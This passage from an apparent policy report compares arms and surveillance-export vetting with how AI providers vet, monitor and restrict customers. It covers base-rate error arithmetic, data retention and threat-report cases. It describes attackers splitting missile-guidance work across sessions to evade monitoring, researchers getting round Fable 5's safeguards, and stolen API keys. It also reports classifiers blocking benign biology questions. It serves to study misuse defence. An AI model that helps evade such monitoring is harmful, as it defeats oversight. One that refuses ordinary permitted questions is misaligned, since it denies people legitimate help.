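Microsoft may also have struggled to learn what its own staff knew. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) adds that investigators had asked whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

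Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists five reforms:

- a stronger review before it signs contracts related to national security;
- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments;
- periodic reviews of its policies as a project or a conflict changes;
- clearer guidance for staff on acceptable use and when to raise a question;
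- a channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

The clearance reform addresses the problem that an employee with a foreign security clearance may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell the employer. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) also singles out this change. None of the reforms requires Microsoft to look at customers' data. Access Now, a digital rights group, has complained that Microsoft hasn't disclosed which services it suspended or which remain active.

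### Cisco in China

Cisco Systems sold networking equipment to China while the government was building the Golden Shield, a national policing and surveillance network. In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China since 1999, sued Cisco in the United States. According to Partners in Justice (2026), they alleged that Cisco had customised its technology to help the authorities track them, knowing that this would lead to torture and other abuse.

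Cisco denied this and said it sold China the same equipment it sold elsewhere. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Cisco in court, describes the sales as lawful. Legality is a much lower standard than the vetting NSO described, since a sale can comply with export law even if the seller expects the buyer to abuse the product. The most damaging evidence about what Cisco could have foreseen was a 2002 internal presentation, which the press obtained in 2008. It listed combating Falun Gong among the goals of the Chinese project. Cisco said the presentation was quoting a Chinese official and did not reflect the company's views, but its staff still had a statement of the customer's intentions.

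A district court dismissed the case, and an appeals court revived parts of it in 2023, according to the Daily Journal's *Supreme Court bars Falun Gong suit against Cisco under Alien Tort Statute* (2026). The US Supreme Court ended the case on 23 June 2026 in a 6–3 decision. The plaintiffs had sued under the Torture Victim Protection Act and the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over some violations of international law. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) explains that courts may no longer create new grounds for lawsuits under the Alien Tort Statute, and that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting.

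The justices did not decide whether Cisco had helped China persecute anyone, and after 15 years no court had tried the allegations. Foreigners can no longer use either statute to sue an American company for aiding and abetting a government that abused them abroad (White & Case, *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, 2026). WhatsApp could win against NSO because it sued under hacking laws over an attack on its own service.

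### Who found the misuse, and how quickly the companies acted

| Company and customer | Was the risk foreseeable? | Who found the alleged misuse? | How long did withdrawal take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO, various governments | Yes. NSO itself listed spying on journalists and activists as a main risk | Researchers, journalists and WhatsApp | Unknown, because NSO doesn't name the customers it cut off |
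| Cellebrite, Serbia | Partly. The tool is easy to abuse, but Serbia was receiving foreign aid for its police | Amnesty International | About 10 weeks after Amnesty's report |
| Sandvine, Egypt | Yes, at the latest from the Citizen Lab's 2018 report | Researchers | Over six years from that report to the promise to leave |
| Microsoft, Unit 8200 | Probably. The customer was an intelligence agency with vast amounts of audio, though Microsoft denies knowing its purpose | Journalists and their sources | 50 days after the Guardian's report |
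| Cisco, China | Probably, given the 2002 presentation. Cisco denies tailoring its products for repression | Falun Gong members, whose claims no court has tried | No withdrawal announced in response to the lawsuit |

In all five cases, outsiders were the first to make the misuse public. The times in the last column understate how long the companies took to respond, because they are counted from a published report rather than from the start of the abuse. Microsoft, for example, hosted Unit 8200's recordings on Azure for about three years, starting in 2022.

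Better prediction would not have solved most of these problems, because a reviewer could already see that a government might use spyware on journalists or an internet filter on news sites. In several cases the company wrote rules against such misuse, then approved the customer without a reliable way to check whether it was following them. Sandvine's case in Egypt was worse because the company had outside evidence of misuse and didn't act on it for years.

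### Scandals are a biased sample

These cases are famous because something went wrong and an outsider proved it or made a serious allegation, so they can't show how often vetting fails. A company that quietly catches an abusive customer and cancels the contract usually has no reason to tell anyone, so counting scandals exaggerates the share of misuse that outsiders find. Successful refusals are even less visible because the abuse never happens. But companies and outsiders have probably both missed some misuse, which would make the vetting look better than it is.

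NSO's figures for 2021 to 2023 are unusual because they include refusals as well as failures. They don't show how many of the refused buyers would have abused Pegasus, so the vetting may have prevented far more harm than the scandals suggest, or it may only have cost NSO money.

In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had declined to supply facial recognition for a California police force's cars and body cameras because the software made more mistakes with women and minorities. He said it had also refused to put the technology on cameras throughout the capital of a country that Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, did not consider free. Microsoft apparently kept to both decisions. But it didn't name the capital, so outsiders can't check whether its refusal prevented the surveillance or another company installed the cameras.

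Leaving a market is harder than refusing to enter it. Cellebrite announced in 2020 that it would stop selling to China and Hong Kong, but The Intercept reported the following year that police in mainland China were still getting its products through resellers. Sandvine seems to have ended its business in Belarus more effectively when it cancelled its contract there, but it could only stop providing updates and support for the equipment it had already delivered.

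A customer banned from a hosted AI model keeps no equipment that it can go on using, but it can try to return under another name or switch to a competitor, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do.

### Assurances that a supplier can't test

Governments are difficult customers to check because they can classify the evidence. After the story about Unit 8200 appeared, the Israeli military told +972 Magazine that Microsoft was not helping, and had not helped, it to store or process data. That statement is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft has said. The company had already confirmed selling cloud and AI services to the defence ministry, and in its second review it found evidence about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands. A supplier that had relied on the military's assurance would have been misled.

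NSO's contracts rely heavily on customers' own assurances. They require each customer to obtain legal approval for its surveillance, investigate allegations against itself and report the results to NSO. An honest agency may do this properly, but one that is spying on the opposition has every reason to clear itself. NSO concedes that a private company has limited power to enforce its terms against a sovereign government. A government can also punish a supplier that insists on conditions, as Anthropic accused the US Department of Defense of doing in their dispute over military use of Claude.

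The evidence Anthropic requests from a government red team has a similar weakness, because the applicant supplies its own redacted report and confirms its own approval process. A provider could depend less on the applicant by asking for the name of an authority outside the agency, such as a court or a parliamentary inspector, that can examine how the agency uses the model. This would help only if that authority were independent and had the right to see the records. Many countries have no such body, which is useful to know before approving access.

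### Privacy promises and what a supplier can still see

Microsoft's promise not to read customers' files protects hospitals and law firms as well as intelligence agencies. If Microsoft searched a customer's data whenever a newspaper made an accusation, honest customers would have good reason to leave. But because of the promise, Microsoft could not confirm what the recordings contained, even after it had evidence that the customer might have broken its terms. The Decoder notes that neither Microsoft nor its lawyers examined the contents.

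An AI provider makes much the same trade when it gives a customer zero data retention. It can partly compensate by keeping records that don't reveal content, such as the number of requests, the number of users and the features they used. In the Microsoft case, records of storage and AI use were enough to justify disabling services. If a police cyber unit got access to a model to test 20 government servers, then sent a million requests a day to translate audio, a reviewer could tell without reading the translations that the work no longer matched the application. Usage records would be much less helpful if the unit made the expected number of requests but aimed its exploits at a newspaper.

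As a compromise in that situation, a provider could adapt NSO's audit log by keeping an encrypted record of requests that its staff may open only after a credible allegation, perhaps with an independent person present. NSO asks for the customer's permission after an allegation, when an abusive customer has the most reason to refuse. A provider could instead get permission in the original contract and suspend access if the customer later withdrew it. Some intelligence agencies would refuse such terms, and the provider would have to decide whether to supply them without a way to investigate misuse.

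Outsiders are also less likely to find misuse that an AI provider misses. Amnesty could identify Pegasus and Cellebrite's tools because they left traces on victims' phones, and the Citizen Lab could recognise Sandvine's equipment by the way it altered internet traffic. An exploit written by a model may carry no sign that a model wrote it, let alone which one. The victim might discover the break-in and identify the attacker without learning which company supplied the model. Unless an insider talks or investigators seize the attacker's computer, the provider's records may be the only evidence connecting it to the attacker.

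## Setting the threshold: error rates, expected harm and worked numbers

However carefully a provider vets its applicants, it will approve some who misuse the model and refuse some who wouldn't have. Stricter reviewers approve fewer dangerous customers but refuse more honest ones. The right balance depends on how common malicious applicants are, how much harm they could do, and how much good the others would do with access.

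### One check, two groups of applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 10 of them (0.1%) are malicious. The provider's reviewers catch 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 5% of legitimate ones. So they turn away 9 malicious applicants and about 500 legitimate ones, and admit 1 malicious applicant. The table repeats the calculation for a group in which 5% are malicious.

| | 0.1% malicious | 5% malicious |
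|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants refused | 9 | 450 |
| Legitimate applicants refused | About 500 | 475 |
| Malicious applicants approved | 1 | 50 |
| Malicious share of those refused | 1.8% | 49% |
| Malicious share of those approved | 0.01% | 0.55% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, and only the base rate, the share of applicants who intend misuse, has changed. When malicious applicants are rare, nearly everyone the reviewers refuse is honest, but an approved customer is very unlikely to be dangerous. When 5% of applicants are malicious, almost half the refusals are correct, but the reviewers approve 50 malicious customers.

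The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same arithmetic to lie detectors. It compared two hypothetical groups, 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and 10,000 employees of security agencies, ten of them spies, and assumed a test more accurate than real polygraphs. Depending on the threshold for failing, 83–98% of the suspects who failed would be guilty, but 95–99.5% of the employees who failed would be innocent. The test was the same for both groups, and the results differed because the base rate of guilt was much lower among the employees. A provider that has vetted established testing firms for years therefore can't assume that the same review will work when it opens the programme to individuals.

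Agencies can investigate people who fail a test instead of dismissing them, although this is expensive. In the group with ten malicious applicants, suppose a second reviewer rechecks the 509 refusals, upholding 90% of the correct ones and overturning 90% of the wrongful ones. About 450 more honest applicants get access, but so does roughly one more malicious applicant. To decide whether the second review is worthwhile, the provider needs to compare the benefit of access with the harm of misuse.

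### A rule for granting access

Let *p* be the chance that an applicant's access leads to misuse, *B* the benefit if it doesn't, and *H* the harm if it does. The expected benefit of approval is (1 − *p*)*B* and the expected harm is *pH*. The provider should grant access if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*

which is the same as

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If *B* is 1 and *H* is 1,000, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A provider should then refuse an applicant with a 1 in 500 chance of misusing the model, even though the applicant is almost certainly honest.

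The relevant *p* is the reviewer's estimate after the check, which may be very different from the base rate. In the safer group, an applicant who failed the check has a 1.8% chance of being malicious, 18 times the limit. Refusing all 509 such applicants loses about 500 units of benefit and prevents 9,000 units of harm. The provider is right to refuse them even though 98% are honest, so a large number of wrongful refusals doesn't by itself show that a check is too strict. If *H* were only 10, the limit would be about 9%, and the same refusals would lose 500 units of benefit to prevent 90 units of harm.

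The second review would restore about 450 units of benefit but let in 0.9 malicious applicants on average, so it is worth doing only if *H* is below about 500.

### Why tiers help

In the riskier group, even applicants who pass the check have a 0.55% chance of being malicious, more than five times the limit. With only one level of access, the provider would have to refuse everyone.

The provider could instead attach conditions, such as a ban on the most dangerous tasks. Suppose these cut *H* to 100 and *B* to 0.8. The limit rises to 0.8/100.8, or about 0.8%, and the applicants who pass now qualify. The table shows the total benefit minus the total harm if the provider approves everyone who passes.

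| | 0.1% malicious | 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | +8,500 | −41,000 |
| Access with conditions | +7,500 | +2,200 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |

Applying the conditions to everyone would lose about 1,000 units of benefit in the safer group, while giving everyone full access would cause great harm in the riskier one. With two tiers, the provider can give the safer group full access and apply the conditions only to the riskier group. This works only if the conditions reduce harm by a larger proportion than they reduce benefit. Conditions that cut both by a fifth would leave the limit at 0.1%.

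### "They will only get it elsewhere"

A supplier can argue that refusing a dangerous customer achieves little if another supplier will serve that customer. President Donald Trump made this argument in November 2018, when he declined to cancel arms contracts with Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. He said Russia and China would take the business.

In the rule, *H* should include only the harm that depends on this supplier's approval. If four-fifths of the harm would happen even if the supplier refused, *H* falls from 1,000 to 200 and the limit rises to about 0.5%.

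*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison in a model of AI risk. The model multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success would do. The AI assistant's contribution is the difference between the result with the assistant and the result without it. For example, suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, of which 1% would succeed without the assistant, 3% with an unprotected assistant and 1.5% with one that has safeguards. The unprotected assistant adds an average of two successful attacks a year, and the one with safeguards adds an average of 0.5.

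Anthropic reasons in a similar way. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model find several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had a reason to play down the problem, because the US government had restricted Fable over the researchers' report. But comparing Fable with other models is the right test, because an attacker who is refused might download a model that gives the same help.

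The right threshold changes as other models improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that helped attackers find the flaw shortly before that would have been dangerous. Every scanner now detects it, so the same help adds nothing. A provider that sets a strict limit when it launches a model therefore needs to recalculate that limit as competitors catch up.

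One reply to the substitution argument is that delay has value. An anonymous biologist writing in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* argues that, because of Chinese models, regulation would delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year. In computer security, defenders could fix many flaws in that time. The delay probably helps less in biology, where developing a new treatment often takes much longer.

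Substitution also reduces the benefit of granting access. If honest customers can get four-fifths of the benefit elsewhere, *B* falls to 0.2 while *H* falls to 200, and the limit returns to 0.1%. Substitution justifies a looser limit only if attackers can switch more easily than honest customers. They may be able to, since a criminal might accept any model, while a hospital's security team may need its employer's approval for each new supplier.

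If five companies offer equally capable hosted models, each can argue that its own refusal would prevent almost nothing, because an attacker could go to another company. They make this true by acting on it, although all five together could keep the attacker out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) studied the safety policies of 12 AI companies, found that several measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Refusing together no longer keeps the attacker out once somebody has published the weights of an equally capable model.

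Finally, a supplier may be responsible for its own conduct regardless of what others would do, as under the complicity rules that some lawyers apply to arms exports. Sometimes there is no other supplier, as with the F-35 parts that only Britain makes.

### Applicants who try again

A 90% detection rate applies to a single attempt, and a malicious applicant can reapply. If each review is independent, the chance of being rejected seven times in a row is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so the applicant has a 52% chance of getting in by the seventh attempt. Under Anthropic's seven-day wait between applications, seven attempts would take about six weeks plus review time.

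Banning second applications would be a mistake, because reapplying corrects most wrongful refusals. The table covers the safer group, on the assumption that everyone who is refused applies again.

| | Malicious applicants | Honest applicants | Chance that one of them is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused once | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| Refused twice | 8 | 25 | 24% |
| Refused three times | 7 | 1 | 85% |

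A reviewer can therefore learn a lot from earlier refusals. An applicant who passes on the first attempt has a 0.01% chance of being malicious. An applicant who fails once and then passes has a 0.19% chance, which is too high for full access but low enough for access with conditions. A reviewer who treated the second application as new would give both applicants the same access.

In practice, repeated reviews of the same applicant aren't independent. A forged certificate that fails once will probably fail again, so repeated attempts are less dangerous than the calculated figure. But an applicant may also learn from each refusal which part of the story to change, which could make later attempts more dangerous.

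Reviewers can recognise a returning applicant by comparing identity documents, company owners, addresses, payment details and the wording of the application, but they can't detect someone who applies once to each of seven providers. EU governments tell each other which arms licences they have refused, partly to stop buyers from shopping around like this. AI providers could do the same, but an honest applicant wrongly refused by one company might then struggle to get access anywhere.

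### What wrongful refusals cost

When a provider wrongly refuses an applicant, society loses the difference between what the applicant would have achieved with access and what they can still achieve without it. The blogger Zvi points out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative to Fable is Opus, which takes over when Fable's safeguards block a request. The loss from a block is then the gap in performance between the two models, which is small for a simple question and may be large for a difficult research problem.

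Biologists have supplied the clearest evidence of the harm from false positives. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test from June 2026, ran 120 ordinary academic questions through Fable 5 in Anthropic's coding tool, and the safeguards blocked 43 of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
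| College medicine | 8 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the questions themselves were not the problem. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but the safeguards blocked more high-school biology questions than virology questions, which suggests that they reacted to the subject rather than the danger.

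Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable switched to the weaker model at the start of almost every session, even when the only input was "hello", according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the firm's own tests also triggered the safeguards on routine security work that would not help an attacker.

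These are blocks on individual requests rather than refusals of applicants, but they show what a scientist faces without special access. Anthropic's August update fixed many of the simplest mistakes, but professional biology remained blocked.

Anthropic made these errors knowingly. It sets its safeguards to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin". It judged *H* in biology to be so large that even a tiny *p* was unacceptable. The biologist on Cremieux's site disputes that judgment and complains that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind Anthropic's risk estimate. That complaint is fair, although some details may need to stay secret to avoid helping attackers.

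Screening can also harm people other than those it refuses. The National Research Council warned that screening could drive away valuable staff or deter them from applying, which would damage national security. Similarly, if skilled defenders give up on applying to a provider, their clients lose protection.

### Where the rule departs from the law

The rule weighs benefits against harms, as some lawyers do when they decide whether a risk is "overriding" under the Arms Trade Treaty. Ana and Tom settled on a 25% risk of serious abuse for the police vehicles, so the rule would allow the sale only if the benefit of protecting patrols were more than a third as large as the harm of the abuse.

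Other legal tests do not allow this comparison. Doubling *B* to 2 would double the rule's limit to 0.2%, but would not change the "clear risk" test that the EU and Britain use. The Swiss test of "more likely than not" amounts to a limit of 50%, which the rule gives only when the benefit and the harm are equal.

A fixed test can produce bad results in individual cases, but it protects against a seller who exaggerates the benefits. A provider that counted its own revenue as a benefit to society might raise *B* from 1 to 3, which would raise the limit from 0.1% to 0.3%. It could reduce the temptation to inflate *B* by using the rule to set a limit for each tier in advance, then applying that limit to every applicant without reconsidering *B* for valuable customers.

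### The chance of misuse is unknown

The most obvious objection to the rule is that nobody knows *p*. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but we can't calculate a rate from that count without knowing how many accounts did security work. Ordinary users may also differ greatly from people who apply for special access.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes only one case of misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, which involved distillation. This is mildly reassuring, but the report covers only notable cases that Anthropic detected.

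The National Research Council observes that screeners never know the true base rate but can often set rough bounds on it. A provider that thoroughly investigated 1,000 approved customers and found no misuse could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, it would need to investigate about 3,000 customers and find no misuse. That is more than the 2,000 organisations and workspaces that OpenAI had approved by September. If investigations caught only half of all misuse, the provider would need to investigate about 6,000 customers and find none.

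Error rates are easier to measure. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring testers to find ways around a provider's identity checks, then estimating how much time an attacker would spend getting past them. A provider could also have testers submit 50 false applications. If 5 got through, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, though the true rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%. To estimate wrongful refusals, the provider could ask new reviewers to investigate a random sample of rejected applicants.

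OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither error rate for their access programmes, so the closest figures are for bans on ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the bans that users appealed, but only 0.4% of all bans. The true share of wrongful bans is probably between the two, because people who deserved a ban have less reason to appeal, and some wrongly banned users don't appeal.

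Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* repeats Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct blocks and leaves out any dangerous requests the safeguards missed, so it isn't an error rate.

A provider could combine such measurements in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind plans to justify releases this way, by showing either that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards control it. Clymer and colleagues wrote their safety case for an imaginary company and call the numbers in it highly uncertain. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a safety case for its customer vetting. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies set a measurable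 target for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed.

### Rare disasters and other people's losses

*H* is uncertain for a different reason. A few disasters may account for most of the total harm, so the average of past cases can be badly misleading. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 misuses do 100 units of harm each and the remaining one does a million. The average is about 1,100, which gives a limit of 0.09%. A provider that has seen 500 misuses has a 61% chance of never having seen a disaster. If it hasn't, it would put *H* at 100 and set the limit at 1%, about eleven times too high.

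Companies describe the disasters they want to prevent. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion. But none of the 12 companies says what probability of such a disaster it would accept, and without that number nobody can calculate a limit for individual customers.

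The rule also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A testing firm and its clients benefit from an exploit-writing model, while the patients of a hospital that a dishonest tester attacks may get nothing from it. The UN Guiding Principles say that a company can't make up for violating some people's human rights by doing good for others. A provider could partly address this objection by giving extra weight to harm to outsiders. Counting that harm twice would lower the limit from 0.1% to 0.05%.

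A lower limit would mean more wrongful refusals. These aren't evenly spread, because a reviewer may give an honest freelancer in Nairobi a higher *p* than an honest employee of a large American bank. A provider could check whether the refusals it later overturns come mostly from particular countries or types of applicant.

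## Conditions on use, checks after access, and withdrawal

Because no reviewer can predict what every customer will do, suppliers attach conditions to an approval and check later whether the customer is following them. Arms exporters mostly check that the weapons are still where they should be, and learn much less about how the buyer uses them. AI providers can learn more about how customers use a model, but only if they keep records that many customers don't want them to keep.

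### What arms inspectors look for

An exporting government usually asks for an end-use certificate, a signed document that names the end user and states what the goods are for. The certificate often includes a promise not to re-export the goods without the exporter's consent. A dishonest buyer can lie in it. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to seek European-made goods through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong. Emails described the buyer as an unnamed research organisation, and the manager claimed that one customer wanted magnetic sensors for civilian biomedical work. But in briefings to the bureau's director, the manager described the arrangement as a way around European trade controls.

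The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks some of the claims foreign buyers make when they order arms from American companies. Before the department issues a licence, officials may confirm that the buyer exists, and after delivery they may check whether the goods arrived. In fiscal year 2025 they began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. They closed more than 350 cases and judged 27% unfavourable. The table gives the main reasons.

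| Reason for an unfavourable result | Cases in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 55 |
| Damaging information about a foreign party, or an unreliable one | 29 |
| No confirmation that the buyer had ordered or received the goods | 20 |
| No confirmation that a foreign party existed | 9 |
| No secure storage | 5 |

Most of these problems concern identity, paperwork or cooperation. A buyer who refuses to cooperate may be hiding a diversion or may just resent the inspection.

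The department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag transactions for possible checks, so the 27% doesn't describe American arms exports as a whole. The unfavourable share was more than 40% in fiscal 2019 and just under a third in fiscal 2021. Buyers may have become more honest since then, or officials may have chosen different cases to check. Regional figures are even harder to interpret. The unfavourable share in South and Central Asia tripled to 50% in 2025, but officials began only about 16 checks there.

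The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme monitors weapons that the US government itself supplies. For the most sensitive items, officials inspect the storage site every year and compare serial numbers with their records. Staff check other items less thoroughly, while carrying out other duties. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes a visit on which an inspector found that some night-vision devices were missing. On another, an official noticed markings on vehicles that suggested the buyer had passed the vehicles to an unauthorised unit.

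American rules require buyers to use weapons only for authorised purposes, get permission before transferring them and keep them secure. An inventory can reveal missing or poorly guarded weapons, but not how buyers used the rest. In 2022 GAO found that the Defense Department had not designed its monitoring to detect unauthorised uses. In Ana and Tom's case, an inspector could find all 60 of the police force's armoured vehicles in the garage a week after officers had used them against protesters.

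Germany and Switzerland also inspect some arms after delivery. Switzerland strengthened its right to do so in 2012, after hand grenades it had sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Syria. Germany began a trial in 2015 that focused on small arms, and requires the buyer's government to agree before the sale that inspections may take place. Both schemes mainly check whether the approved recipient still has the weapons. This could reveal a transfer like that of the grenades, but not misuse by the approved recipient, such as a police force shooting demonstrators with its rifles.

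More inspectors help with the problems that inspections can detect. The Intercept (2025) reports that early reviews criticised the tracking of sensitive American weapons in Ukraine, and that later reviews found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its checks. But officials at several American posts told GAO that fighting or restrictions by the host government had kept them away from weapons stores. Since 2022 the Defense Department has let buyers in hostile environments count their own weapons and report the results.

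### The conditions on an AI customer

AI providers have adapted several of these conditions for hosted models.

| Purpose | Arms trade | AI access | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent diversion | Promise not to re-export | Bans on resale and on use in products for outsiders | The customer passes on an exploit that the model wrote |
| Limit the amount | Quantity on the licence | Limits on the number of users | An approved user runs requests for a colleague |
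| Keep it secure | Locked stores, serial numbers | Short-lived credentials, managed devices | A thief works from inside the customer's network |
| Check its use | Occasional visits | Stored requests and automated flags | The records don't show whether a test was authorised |
| Enforce the terms | No further deliveries | Narrower access or none | The customer keeps what it has already made |

Anthropic can remove a customer from its security programme for using it to serve outside clients without approval. A testing firm that wants to serve clients must name a security contact and a company officer who approves the service, and explain who will operate the model and what clients will receive. These details make someone at the firm responsible, but Anthropic still has to notice if the firm later gives a client direct access.

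User limits are easier to enforce because the provider's software counts the accounts, though it can't tell who is using each one. In Anthropic's two higher tiers, every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 users, so a firm can't exceed it by making extra people administrators.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage when somebody steals a login. Attackers whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. If the key had expired after seven days, as Anthropic's lowest security tier now requires, they would have lost at least two of those weeks unless they had also stolen its replacement. Anthropic has found malware that does steal replacements. It was disguised as a tool for cheap AI access and kept sending new logins from the victim's computer to the attacker.

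Restricting where a credential works can stop some of these thefts. OpenAI accepts API requests for its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model only from network addresses that the customer has listed in advance. A thief who copies an API key to a computer elsewhere cannot use it there, but one who controls a computer on the customer's network may still be able to reach the model.

Even a perfect review of the approved customers might not have prevented the April 2026 breach of Mythos Preview, a case of diversion through a contractor. Criminals have since shown interest in similar routes. One Russian-speaking attacker broke into an AI vendor's testing system, stole its API keys and then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed.

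### Data retention and the customers who refuse it

To check how a customer uses a model, a provider needs a record of the customer's requests. Since launching Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company then deletes them automatically unless it needs them for a safety investigation or must legally keep them longer.

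Providers want this period because one request may reveal little. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software. In a later conversation, the user asks about remote access and what security tools can detect. An honest researcher could ask any of these questions, but together they may suggest an attack.

Anthropic's cases support this argument. Weapons engineers in northern Yemen divided their work on missile guidance among many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. They also ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion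 chatbot, and no single conversation showed how the studio deceived users or made money from them.

Honest customers also have good reasons to refuse data retention. A law firm may have promised its clients that nobody outside the firm will read their files, and a bank has to account for every company that stores its data. A provider's archive would be a valuable target for thieves.

In an August risk report, Anthropic said that data retention posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quoted that warning in reporting on OpenAI's alternative, which would let business customers keep zero data retention. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the end of August, it announced its own alternative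 and let eligible customers use the model without retention in the meantime.

In November, 30-day retention was still the default and the exemption was temporary, so the title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. But within three months, Anthropic had loosened a rule that it considered essential, after customers complained and while a competitor was offering them what they wanted.

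OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describe the two alternatives. Both let software examine a customer's requests over time without giving the provider's staff access to the content.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records stay | On the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can decrypt | In the customer's own cloud account |
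| Who investigates an alert | The customer, using its own records | The customer's staff |
| What the provider's staff learn | The type and severity of the risk | No content; the announcement describes no separate report to Anthropic |
| What happens in a dispute | The customer may share the content with OpenAI | The announcement doesn't specify |

OpenAI already uses its system, Private Safety Processing, for some of its most dangerous capabilities. A customer that wants GPT-6 Cyber without data retention must set it up first. Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can choose which parts to switch on. They pay their cloud company for any storage, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

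Both systems suit a bank worried about a stolen login or a rogue employee, because its security team wants to know about the problem and can read the evidence. They work less well if the customer's managers are behind the misuse, because those managers would receive the full alert. OpenAI would still receive a limited warning and could act on it. Anthropic says its enforcement systems continue to apply to customers without data retention, but it hasn't explained how its staff would investigate a customer who ignored the alerts.

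An honest penetration tester with permission to write exploits might trigger severe cyber alerts every working day. If OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of the risk, they can't distinguish that tester from one attacking a server without authorisation. A provider could reduce this problem by requiring testers to record each authorised target before they start, so that software could flag requests about any other system.

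According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse even under zero data retention, because American law requires it to report apparent cases. Customers accept this limit on their privacy, so they might accept another narrow exception for credible evidence of a serious attack.

### What monitoring has found

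Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes cases in seven areas: cyberattacks, covert political influence, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. The table shows how long some of the activity lasted and how Anthropic found it.

| Customer or attacker | How long the activity ran | What led Anthropic to it |
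|---|---|---|
| Platform giving virologists in unsupported regions covert access | Start not published; continued for weeks after a ban in May 2026 | Claude's safeguards blocked a request about making a virus more dangerous |
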